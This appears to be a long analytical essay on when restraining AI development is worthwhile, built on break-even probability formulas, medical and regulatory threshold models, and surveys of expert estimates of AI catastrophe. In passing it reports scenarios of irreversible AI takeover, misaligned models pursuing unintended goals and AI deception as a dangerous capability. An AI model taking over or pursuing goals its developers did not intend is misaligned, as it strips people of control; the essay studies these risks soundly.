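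Zuckerberg has been candid about how uncertain the bet was. Dina (2026) recounts in *Zuckerberg admits Meta spent $200B on AI without knowing it would work* that he committed "$100B or $200B" after asking his chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, whether Wang was sure. Wang answered that it was not at all clear it would work. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, kept warning that failure would be enormously expensive. In July 2026 Zuckerberg told staff that the bets had not come to fruition, and in October he told investors that "our investments are paying off".

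Spending money on a doubtful bet can be rational if the prize is large enough. Wang's doubts therefore don't refute Zuckerberg's reasoning, but they make it more important to know how likely he thought success was.

### Losses that fall on other people

A bigger problem is that the table lists only Meta's losses. Pichai explicitly limits his claim to Alphabet in the same way, with the phrase "for us here". In both columns of Zuckerberg's table, superintelligence is useful and safe, so the table omits outcomes in which it isn't. Lichtenberg reports that Wang himself warned in November 2026 that humanity might lose control of superintelligence. That possibility needs a separate column, and most of the losses in it would fall on people who don't own Meta shares.

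The loss assigned to misspending is also too small from society's point of view. Technology stocks lost more than $5 trillion in value when the dot-com bubble burst, as Lazarus notes, and Zuckerberg admits that AI could follow the same pattern. If many companies overbuild at once, the crash may hurt investors and workers elsewhere.

In economics, the *private* loss from a decision is what it costs the person who makes it, and the *social* loss is what it costs everyone, including that person. The two can differ greatly. Suppose that building fast would earn a company $100 billion in expectation but raise the chance of a disaster by one percentage point, and that the disaster would do $100 trillion of damage. A company worth $2 trillion can lose no more than $2 trillion, so the extra risk costs its owners at most $20 billion in expectation. They gain at least $80 billion on net, while the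 extra risk adds $1 trillion in expected damage to the world.

Courts can narrow the gap by making companies pay for harm to others. Meta agreed to pay US states about $18 billion over a decade to settle claims about its effect on teenagers' mental health. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, according to Gerut. Meta plans to appeal. The order came eight years after the scandal broke, and after Meta had made most of the relevant decisions. A company also can't pay more than it has, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

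Zuckerberg thinks pressure from customers is enough to keep AI companies careful. He wrote in September 2026 that people won't want AI agents that disobey them, so companies have "a strong natural incentive" to make models more aligned. He added that Meta had delayed its own agent, Muse, over safety and security concerns. The incentive to please customers is real and should fix many everyday faults, but it protects customers from faults they can notice. Someone attacked with a weapon that an obedient AI helped to design may never have been a customer. In *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*, Yank-Jacobs (2026) accuses Zuckerberg of addicting teenagers to social media with little thought for the consequences. If that is right, even a company's own users may keep using a product that harms them.

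### Benefits that reach users

A defender of speed can fairly reply that the table also leaves out benefits to other people. Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 percent of its value and the rest goes to everyone else. In his essay, Zuckerberg promises free versions of Meta's AI for billions of people and the lowest possible price for those who want more computing power.

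Nordhaus's ratio could reverse the result of the example. If the company's $100 billion were 2 percent of the total value, the world would gain $5 trillion, more than the $1 trillion of expected damage. But if the disaster would do $600 trillion of damage, the expected damage would be $6 trillion and building fast would again be a mistake. A company can therefore be too cautious or too reckless for society's good, and we can't tell which from its own profits.

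However, Nordhaus's ratio is an average across many technologies, and it applies to new value. Much of what Meta would lose by being late would go to its competitors, so it is not new value. If Google or OpenAI released a similar system first, people would use that one and lose only what Meta would have added, such as a lower price or a better product. In 2024, David Cahn, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia, described the spending as a "cycle of competitive escalation", in which companies invest more out of fear of one another than because they can see the revenue.

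A company's fear of falling behind is a reason not to slow down alone. If a rule slowed every competitor equally, none would fall behind the others, and they could still compete on price. Users would have to wait longer for better products and cures, and the harm from that delay could be very large. But Zuckerberg's table doesn't include that harm, so it can justify Meta's spending without showing that the whole industry should move as fast.

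## The break-even probability

We could not use Zuckerberg's table to decide what Meta should do until we supplied a probability, and the case for restraint lacks one too. A rough estimate is enough if it shows whether the probability of danger is above or below the point where restraint becomes the better choice. We can calculate that point from the losses.

*Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) describes a rule from weather forecasting. Someone who can pay a cost *C* to avoid a loss *L* from bad weather should pay whenever the forecast probability of that weather exceeds *C*/*L*. The town in the flood example could spend 1 million to avoid losing 100 million, so its break-even probability was 1 percent.

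The rule assumes that protection always works and never does damage of its own. Neither assumption is safe for AI.

### When restraint is imperfect or risky

Let *p* be the probability that AI causes a catastrophe if nobody restrains it, and let *L* be the loss from that catastrophe. Restraint causes a loss *c* whether AI is dangerous or safe, and it prevents a share *e* of catastrophes.

1. If we proceed, the expected loss is *p* × *L*.
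2. If we restrain AI, we pay *c* and still suffer the catastrophes that restraint fails to prevent. The expected loss is *c* + *p* × (1 − *e*) × *L*.
3. Restraint has the lower expected loss when *p* × *e* × *L* is greater than *c*.
4. Restraint therefore pays when *p* is greater than *c*/(*eL*).

Restraint might also cause a disaster. A pause could let a dictatorship take the lead, or a government could keep the surveillance powers it acquired to enforce the pause. If restraint adds a chance *r* of another loss *M*, its expected loss rises to *c* + *rM*, and the threshold becomes (*c* + *rM*)/(*eL*).

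Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 and restraint costs 10, in whatever units we like.

| Restraint | Calculation | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents every catastrophe | 10 / 1,000 | 1% |
| Prevents one catastrophe in five | 10 / (0.2 × 1,000) | 5% |
| Prevents one in five and adds a 1% chance of another loss of 1,000 | (10 + 10) / (0.2 × 1,000) | 10% |

In every row the loss from a catastrophe is a hundred times the loss from restraint, yet the probability needed to justify restraint rises tenfold across the rows. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 7 percent should favour restraint in the first two rows and oppose it in the third. If restraint prevented only one catastrophe in 200, the threshold would be 200 percent, so restraint would not be justified however dangerous AI was.

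The product *p* × *e* is the amount by which restraint lowers the probability of catastrophe. Thornley compares pauses by this reduction, regardless of the initial risk. If two pauses have equal downsides and lower the risk equally, either both are worthwhile or neither is.

People argue far more about *L* than about *e*, although halving either one doubles the threshold. We can estimate *e*, which measures how well restraint would work, from *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying AI treaties. It borrows an illustrative scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI development at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance would fall to about 40 percent. That regime would prevent 35 of every 75 catastrophes, so *e* is about 0.47. With the costs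 in the table, the threshold would be about 2 percent. The group's figures are based on judgment rather than measurement.

### Why textbooks give a different formula

Textbooks often give the threshold as *c*/(*c* + *L*) because they assume that restraint causes a loss only if the technology is safe. The expected loss from restraint is then (1 − *p*) × *c*. If restraint always works, it is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, which rearranges to the textbook formula. If *c* is 10 and *L* is 1,000, the textbook threshold is 0.99 percent, while the simpler formula, *c*/*L*, gives 1 percent. The difference matters only when *c* and *L* are closer together. If *c* were 500, the textbook threshold would be 33 percent and the simpler formula would give 50 percent.

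The textbook formula also works for the flood if we use the extra costs of choosing wrongly, which were 1 million and 99 million. The threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1 percent, as before.

A government that restrains AI must pay its inspectors whether AI is dangerous or safe, but delayed cures are a loss only if AI is safe. If *k* is the cost of enforcement and *b* is the value of the delayed benefits, restraint is worthwhile when *p* exceeds (*k* + *b*)/(*eL* + *b*). This threshold is almost the same as *c*/(*eL*) when the delayed benefits are small compared with the catastrophe that restraint would prevent.

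### Thresholds in medicine

Doctors have used this method for half a century. In 1975 Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer asked how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it, if no further test is available. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives their answer as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is how much the treatment helps a patient who has the disease and *H* is how much it harms a patient who doesn't. This equals *H*/(*H* + *B*), the textbook formula.

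The threshold can be very low or very high. Malaria can kill quickly, so a doctor may treat it even when it is not very likely. Doctors want to be almost certain that a suspicious patch on the lung is cancer before starting chemotherapy. Both examples come from *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing*.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also consider treatments that work only some of the time, using a trial of the blood thinner rivaroxaban in patients who had already had a blood clot. Another clot formed in 7.1 percent of patients on a placebo and 1.3 percent of those on the drug, so the drug prevented about 81 percent of new clots. They put the added risk of major bleeding at 4.8 percent. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, a doctor should prescribe the drug when a patient's risk of another clot exceeds 0.048/0.812, or 5.9 percent. This threshold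 has the form *c*/(*eL*), with the loss from a clot set at 1.

Most patients think a bleed is about three quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold to 4.4 percent. For those who would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, the threshold is 0.3 percent. Two patients with the same risk can therefore make different choices without either being wrong about the facts. Some of the disagreement about AI may arise in the same way, since people who agree about the risks can still differ over how bad it would be to delay a cure or lose a distant future.

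The trial also shows how easily the formula can give a wrong answer. With the same figures, the older version gives a threshold of 83 percent, which no doctor would follow. It counts the risk of another clot twice, once as the probability of disease and once in the harm from leaving it untreated. People can make the same mistake with AI. If *p* is the chance that an AI has goals harmful to humanity, we should reduce *L* to allow for the possibility that people stop it in time. But if *p* is the chance that AI causes extinction, it already allows for that possibility, and reducing *L* as well would make restraint look much less worthwhile than it is.

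Even in medicine, few doctors calculate thresholds when treating patients. Djulbegovic and colleagues complain that treatment guideline panels routinely recommend thresholds without showing how they reached them.

### Running the formula backwards

People who argue that we should slow AI down because its downside dwarfs the cost of delay are implicitly making a claim about probability, which we can ask them to defend. Suppose a catastrophe would be a thousand times as bad as the delay, and slowing down would prevent half of all catastrophes. Slowing down is then worthwhile only if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.2 percent. If a catastrophe would be only ten times as bad, the probability must be above 20 percent.

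By the same test, someone who accepts the thousandfold difference and still opposes restraint must think that the probability of catastrophe is below 0.2 percent, that restraint would prevent far fewer than half of catastrophes, or that restraint has serious risks of its own. Castro and McLaughlin take the first view when they call an AI catastrophe wildly improbable. Barnett relies mostly on the other two. Druzin and colleagues' premise that the probability is "above zero" would justify restraint only if restraint sacrificed nothing or the loss from a catastrophe were infinite.

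We can roughly estimate the break-even probability by counting lives. About 62 million people die each year, and extinction would kill about eight billion. Suppose AI could eventually prevent every death and restraint would set medicine back by a year. The delay would then lead to about 62 million deaths, or about 0.8 percent of the number extinction would kill. This is close to the one percentage point per year of pause that Barnett's critic suggested.

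A ten-year setback would lead to 620 million deaths and raise the threshold to about 8 percent. If restraint prevented only half of extinctions, the threshold would be about 16 percent. If AI could also prevent only a quarter of deaths, the threshold would fall to about 4 percent. These figures treat all deaths as equally bad, and counting years of life would change them. Even so, the threshold isn't negligible for someone who cares only about people alive today, though it is for someone who also counts all future generations, provided restraint doesn't put those generations at risk too.

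AI might also make the survivors enormously rich, but it isn't obvious how strongly that should count against delay. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for AI that could do all economically valuable work and make the economy grow much faster. In their model, a planner with realistic risk aversion would pay a great deal to prevent extinction, and might prefer not to develop such AI at all unless the risk could be eliminated. That preference reverses only if people's well-being can keep rising without limit as they get richer. Critics of restraint who appeal to vast future wealth therefore need to say how much more wealth would improve the lives of people who are already very rich.

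Large numbers can also hide a disagreement about the risks of restraint. *Pausing AI is positive expected value*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers the objections that a pause would sacrifice the benefits of good AI and that stopping progress would itself be a form of doom. Its author says that neither objection makes a case against pausing under any reasonable choice of numbers. In the post's calculation, the value of a good AI future is so large that it outweighs even the enormous negative value assigned to a bad one.

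If a good future is worth that much, however, a pause that never ended would be about as bad as a catastrophe, since either would forfeit that future. *M* is then roughly equal to *L*, the ordinary harm from delay hardly matters, and a pause is worthwhile only if *p* × *e* is greater than *r*. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent and a pause would reduce it by a fifth, or 2 percentage points. The pause would then be a mistake if it had a 3 percent chance of becoming permanent. Three percent seems too high an estimate for a short pause, but it is plausible for a worldwide ban with no agreed way to end it.

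### When nobody can name a probability

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses a related method when regulators cannot estimate probabilities at all. In the first example in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein 2024), a cybersecurity rule would cost $100 million and bring benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Nobody can say which benefits are more likely, but the government should adopt the rule because even the smallest benefit exceeds the cost. In the second, a new technology would cost society $500 million and bring benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion, so banning it would be a bad idea for the same reason.

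Sunstein calls this break-even analysis, although in these examples no probability could reverse the decision. The method is more useful when the cost falls within the range of possible benefits. Suppose the cybersecurity rule would bring benefits of either $50 million or $5 billion. Its expected benefits would then exceed its cost if the chance of the larger benefit were above about 1 percent. An official who couldn't estimate that chance might still be confident that it was more than 1 percent.

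Sunstein also uses the term *bounded uncertainty* for cases in which experts can put limits on a probability but can't be more precise. They might know, for example, that the risk of a catastrophe is between 1 and 5 percent. With the costs in the earlier table, restraint would be right anywhere in that range if it always worked, but wrong throughout the range if it prevented only one catastrophe in five. The experts would need a better estimate only if the threshold fell between their limits.

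This partly answers Sunstein's doubts about AI. He asks whether the chance of AI causing horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent, and he doesn't see how anyone could know. If the threshold is 5 percent, we don't have to choose among these figures, because all four are above it. But we still have to rule out figures below 5 percent, and many people who oppose restraint would dispute that.

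The method fails when the losses have no bounds. Sunstein imagines a technology whose costs and benefits might each be anything from zero to $900 billion, but the benefits could be higher still, and the costs could be far higher if it caused human extinction. If nobody can assign probabilities to these outcomes, break-even analysis gives no basis for choosing between banning the technology and permitting it. As *L* grows, *c*/(*eL*) shrinks towards zero, so a supporter of restraint can justify it at any probability by imagining a large enough catastrophe. An opponent can likewise justify rejecting restraint by imagining a large enough *M*.

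### Stop, monitor or allow

A doctor who is unsure about a diagnosis can also order a test. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added this option and found that it requires two probability thresholds. Below the lower one, the doctor should withhold treatment without testing. Above the higher one, the doctor should treat immediately. Between them, the doctor should test and base treatment on the result. The thresholds depend on the reliability and risks of the test and on the benefits and harms of the treatment.

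Kaivanto's model gives a regulator a similar set of choices. It uses signal detection theory, a branch of statistics about telling signal from noise. The regulator first picks a specific intervention, such as stopping a product's sale, and estimates the loss from each of four possible outcomes.

| | Regulator stops the technology | Regulator allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Technology is harmful | Correct stop | Miss |
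| Technology is harmless | False alarm | Correct approval |

The losses from stopping must include any new dangers the intervention creates. Kaivanto's example is the international ban on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer. Some of the substitutes were toxic to laboratory animals, and some were much more expensive, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poor countries. A regulator has to count such harms whether the original technology was dangerous (a correct stop) or not (a false alarm). They have the same role as *rM* in the break-even formula.

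The regulator then looks at the evidence, which the model reduces to a single score. Harmful technologies tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the scores overlap. The distance between the two groups' average scores, *d*, measures how well the evidence separates them. Its unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores in each group are spread. If *d* is 0.2, a harmful technology outscores a harmless one only 56 percent of the time, little better than chance. If *d* is 2, it does so 92 percent of the time.

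Finally, the regulator chooses a cutoff and stops any technology that scores above it. A lower cutoff prevents more misses but causes more false alarms. The best cutoff depends on the ratio of expected costs that we met earlier, which in full is:

*R* = [(1 − *p*) × (cost of false alarm − cost of correct approval)] / [*p* × (cost of miss − cost of correct stop)]

At the best cutoff, a harmful technology is exactly *R* times as likely as a harmless one to get that score. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, and harmless technologies score zero on average, the best cutoff is *d*/2 + ln(*R*)/*d*, where ln is the natural logarithm. When *R* is one, the cutoff is halfway between the two averages. With the four costs from the break-even formula, *R* equals one exactly when *p* is (*c* + *rM*)/(*eL*). A regulator with no useful evidence should therefore follow the break-even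 rule.

When the evidence is useful, the cutoff determines which of the three policies is best. The regulator should stop the technology at once if the cutoff is so low that practically any score would exceed it, and allow the technology if the cutoff is so high that practically no score would reach it. Otherwise, the regulator should wait and monitor. Kaivanto uses a separate number to represent how small the chance of a surprising score must be before the regulator stops waiting. Choosing that number is a matter of judgment.

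The table below applies the formula to a case in which perfect restraint causes a loss of 10 and a catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000. The break-even probability is 1 percent.

| Evidence | 5% chance of danger | 0.5% chance of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (*d* = 0.2) | Stop | Allow |
| Strong (*d* = 2) | Monitor, with a cutoff that stops 97% of harmful and 43% of harmless technologies | Monitor, with a cutoff that stops 74% of harmful and 9% of harmless technologies |

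The regulator with weaker evidence should act sooner because there is little point in waiting for a test result that almost certainly won't change the decision. Waiting may still be sensible if scientists will soon have a better test. With strong evidence, even a technology with a 0.5 percent chance of being dangerous deserves monitoring, because an alarming result would justify stopping it.

Kaivanto uses this result to explain why people take extreme positions on AI. If they don't trust the scientists or the regulators, the evidence is worthless to them, and they rely on their own view of the losses and probabilities. A small difference in those views can then lead one person to demand that AI be shut down and another to demand that governments remove every restriction. This is plausible, though people who trust the same scientists also disagree sharply about AI.

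The model also conflicts with some philosophers' view that we should ignore any risk below a fixed probability. Kaivanto points out that whether a probability is small enough to ignore depends on the losses and the quality of the evidence. The model requires every loss to be finite, so it is incompatible with treating a value as so sacred that no benefit could justify harming it. People who do this are in effect assigning an infinite loss, and no evidence could persuade them to accept the risk.

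Even when the model recommends stopping, Kaivanto would still have regulators compare all the interventions that qualify, counting the direct cost of carrying out each one, and choose the one with the greatest net benefit. He admits that interest groups would fight over every number in the calculation.

### Why sandboxes don't suit general-purpose models

For many products, regulators can learn the missing numbers in a *regulatory sandbox*, which lets a company test a product on real customers for a limited time under supervision. Most sandboxes began with financial products, and a test usually lasts about six months. Because few people use the product during the test, neither error can do much damage. The small scale keeps the regulator in the range where monitoring is the best policy, and both sides learn what losses wider use would cause. Britain's medicines regulator has a sandbox for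 medical AI, and the EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one for AI.

Kaivanto thinks this approach doesn't suit general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. To use a sandbox properly, the regulator must be able to list what people will do with the product and estimate the costs of each error. That is possible for software that reads X-rays. But a general-purpose model can write code, make telephone calls and carry out tasks online, and criminals will find uses for it that neither the company nor the regulator thought of. People can also run some of these models on their own computers in any country. If sandboxes work for such models, Kaivanto says, a different theory will have to justify them.

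This is a good objection to relying on a six-month trial, but the break-even formula can still be useful for general-purpose AI. A regulator can tell that extinction would be worse than almost any other outcome without a complete list of the technology's uses. It can then calculate a threshold from a lower limit on that loss, an upper limit on the losses from restraint and a cautious guess at how well restraint would work. If the probability of catastrophe is clearly above the threshold, a complete list is unlikely to change the answer, unless restraint could itself cause a comparable disaster.

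## What is known about the probabilities

Published estimates of AI risk that a regulator could use in the break-even formula range from well below 1 percent to 75 percent. Part of this gap reflects real disagreement about AI, and the rest arises because the estimates don't all concern the same disaster or period.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The most widely quoted figure dates from October 2023, when Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some of them how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321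 people answered this question and that the middle 90 percent of their answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes how headlines about an AI survey all reported some version of a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. But the survey question had no deadline, and it also covered futures in which people survive but are disempowered.

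The mean is far above the median because a minority of researchers gave very high answers, and the median doesn't depend on how high those answers are. Someone who thinks each researcher is equally likely to be right should use the mean, since expected loss is proportional to the probability.

Grace and colleagues found that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Respondents also disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, so we can't assume that everyone who sees a serious risk favors slowing down.

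These answers predate most of the recent progress in AI. Katja Grace wrote in July 2025 that results from a 2024 survey should be out soon, in reply to AlexChalk's forum question *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). Kauk was still using the 2023 answers for comparison in November 2026.

Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5 percent among the audience at a Harvard event, who answered a nearly identical question before it began. People who attend an event on AI risk are presumably more worried than most.

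Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 question and got a median answer of 10 percent, with the middle 90 percent of models between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. More expensive models tended to give higher figures. Kauk thinks the apparent consensus probably reflects what people have written, including earlier polls. Adding the models' answers to the researchers' would count some of the same opinions twice.

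### Forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to predict rare and distant events, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament brought together experts on various threats and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another.

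The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median superforecaster said 0.38 percent, and three quarters of the superforecasters said 1 percent or less. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss these results in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), quoting the study organisers' finding that few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others.

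The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked them about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios.

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
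|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

To get a single probability from the table, we would need to know how likely rapid progress is. The panel may underestimate that likelihood. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the previous survey, the experts' median prediction was that by the end of 2026, AI could complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time. A model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before that survey closed.

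Some estimates are much higher, but they are for much smaller disasters. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's reasons between rounds. The experts thought that if organisations and governments carried on as usual, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk would each have at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. For dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, the average estimate was 21.5 percent.

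However, "catastrophic" here could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses (less than Meta alone expects to spend in 2026), or severe damage to something intangible, such as democracy. So the 21.5 percent, like Amodei's 25 percent, is not a chance of extinction.

### Estimates from people in the industry

Individual researchers at AI companies have given some of the highest estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several, including Hubinger's and Irving's, and notes how much their conditions differ. Hubinger's "greater than 10 percent" covers the next decade, while Irving's 50 percent has no stated deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction within three years at 70 percent, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

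The 75 percent figure used earlier to estimate how well restraint might work comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). It is the group's figure for the chance of an irreversible AI takeover if companies go at full speed from AI that can do all coding to AI that beats top experts at virtually every mental task, which the group supposes would take a year and a half. The group says it is highly uncertain and offers the numbers "for the sake of example".

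In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) in its existing models from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It kept its rating for the risk from AI that automates research at "low", but with less confidence, because its best tests had become too easy for the models.

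A rating of "low" isn't a probability that we can compare with a threshold. It also doesn't conflict with Hubinger's figure, which covers a decade in which models will improve.

### Whether AI will soon save lives

Supporters of acceleration also need a probability, and there is less evidence for one. The most useful figures come from the same expert panel, which considered the benefits of AI in June and July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (2026) reports that tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expects them to kill 1.65 million in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. US life expectancy is 79 now, and the median forecast for 2100 is 85 if progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid.

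Because the panel considered both dangers and benefits, we can roughly compare them. Rapid progress reduces deaths from the three diseases by 1.15 million in 2050. If that annual reduction held for fifty years, it would save about 58 million lives. Rapid progress also raises the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 from 2 to 10 percent. Such a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity, or roughly 800 million people, so the extra 8 percentage points mean at least 64 million more expected deaths.

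The two totals are close, but both are probably too small, because the first leaves out every other disease and the second is calculated for a catastrophe that kills only a tenth of humanity. The panel's forecasts therefore don't show which side is right, but they show that neither side can treat the losses the other warns about as trivial.

They also give little information about how many lives AI could save soon. Many panellists doubted that treatments discovered by AI would greatly reduce deaths from these diseases in the near term, because people die of them mainly where health systems are weak and incomes are low. WTW (2025), an actuarial consultancy, lists advances that could plausibly happen within a decade. Curing Alzheimer's disease would add about three months to average life expectancy, and doubling the effectiveness of cancer treatment would add about six. WTW calls these subjective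 illustrations and doesn't estimate how likely any of them are. Without such probabilities, we can't estimate how many deaths a short pause would cause.

### Whether a pause would work

None of the surveys above asked how much a pause would reduce the danger. The panel's slow and rapid scenarios come closest, but they describe different possible futures rather than the effect of a policy. AI might progress slowly because researchers hit a technical obstacle. A government that held AI to the same speed when it could go faster would have to deal with cheating and foreign rivals.

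Saeri and colleagues asked experts what would happen if organisations and governments adopted "pragmatic mitigations". In the experts' estimates, the number of risks with more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm fell from 18 to five, though all 24 risks stayed above 5 percent. This suggests that experts expect precautions to help, but the precautions they considered did not amount to a pause.

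By the earlier calculation, the AI Futures Project's cap on risk would prevent about 47 percent of catastrophes. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds a model on the group's judgments. In that model, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 8 percent if a company does safety research first and then resumes development, which would prevent 89 percent of catastrophes.

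Gan's result depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which "nobody has measured". If research were less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy could keep the danger below the model's monthly limit without delaying AI by more than a year. Gooen, who expects even $100 billion of safety spending to achieve little, would presumably assume much lower productivity. People who agree on the probability of catastrophe could therefore still take opposite sides because they disagree about how productive safety research is.

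### Are the numbers good enough to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on any of these estimates of existential risk. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify one. An insurer predicts car accidents from past accidents among similar drivers, but human extinction by AI has no close precedent. Astronomers can combine records of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate the chance of a large one, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. The third way is personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

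The pseudonymous writer titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would forecast the risk from today's AI, not from the systems that people fear. Such an extrapolation would probably give a very low chance of extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that forecasters with good track records can be trusted on extinction risk, because skill at predicting elections may not transfer and a track record can hide large errors about rare events. They compare a forecaster who always gives the true probability with one who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. With a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better, so the second could put a one-in-a-million risk at 1 percent without the error showing up in practice.

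This is a strong objection to relying on small probabilities, but it weakens as the probabilities grow. By the paper's own formula, only about ten thousand forecasts would be needed to expose a forecaster who never went below 10 percent. The concern that skill may not transfer applies at any probability.

They also argue that the estimates are probably too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The Harvard audience shows how large such an effect can be, but not how much it has distorted the other surveys.

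Their final argument, about legitimacy, is that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and "experts guessed 10 percent" is a weak one. The legal scholar Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that their standard would invalidate a huge number of existing laws. Governments already act on pandemics and climate change without exact probabilities.

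Tokson also thinks the estimates are better supported than Narayanan and Kapoor allow. We can ask separately how likely it is that AI will surpass people, that it will be misaligned and that the species it displaces will die out, then multiply the answers. Each question has some relevant history, such as chess programs, systems that pursued the wrong goal and extinctions caused by humans. Splitting up a forecast this way is useful because it makes the forecast easier to criticise. But the history leaves plenty of room for disagreement at every step, so the three answers are guesses and so is their product. Tokson also writes that a majority of AI experts put the risk at 10 percent or more, which overstates Grace and colleagues' finding that 38 to 51 percent do.

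I think the best objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay came from a reader, who argued that uncertainty about existential risk also weakens the case against restricting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* existential risk, but it is hard to see how they know this if nobody can estimate that risk. They recommend policies that would be helpful even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to be helpful if it were high.

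Another reader pointed out that policymakers need to know what a policy would change, and they can't learn that from an overall probability of doom. If we were certain to deflect an asteroid, the chance of it killing us would be zero, but we would still need to deflect it. The AI surveys have the same problem. Some of the institute's panellists expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. Their low estimates assume that governments will act, so they aren't evidence that government action is unnecessary. The formula requires the probability *without* restraint, as in Williams's estimate and the AI Futures Project's example.

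### From "nobody knows" to a conclusion

Some people argue from our ignorance rather than from estimates. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of reasoning that because nobody can predict how AI will go, it will be fine. Cowen had written that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, and that we should "take the plunge" with AI as well.

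Alexander calls this the *safe uncertainty fallacy*. He imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. We would have no idea what it would do, and that uncertainty would not be reassuring.

Cowen could repair the argument by pointing out that no major invention has ever killed everyone. Alexander answers that more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced their predecessors, which suggests a risk near 100 percent, but both comparisons need a defence. Cowen couldn't show that extinction is unlikely by calling it only one of countless possible futures, because we can make the list of futures as long as we like, and the number of futures doesn't determine how likely each one is.

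Alexander makes a similar mistake when he says that we should assign a probability of 50 percent to a statement if we are totally uncertain about it. If we knew nothing about whether AI will kill everyone, some people or nobody, this rule would give each outcome a 50 percent chance, for a total of 150 percent. He reached his own estimate of 33 percent for extinction by thinking about AI, as he asks Cowen to do, rather than by applying this rule.

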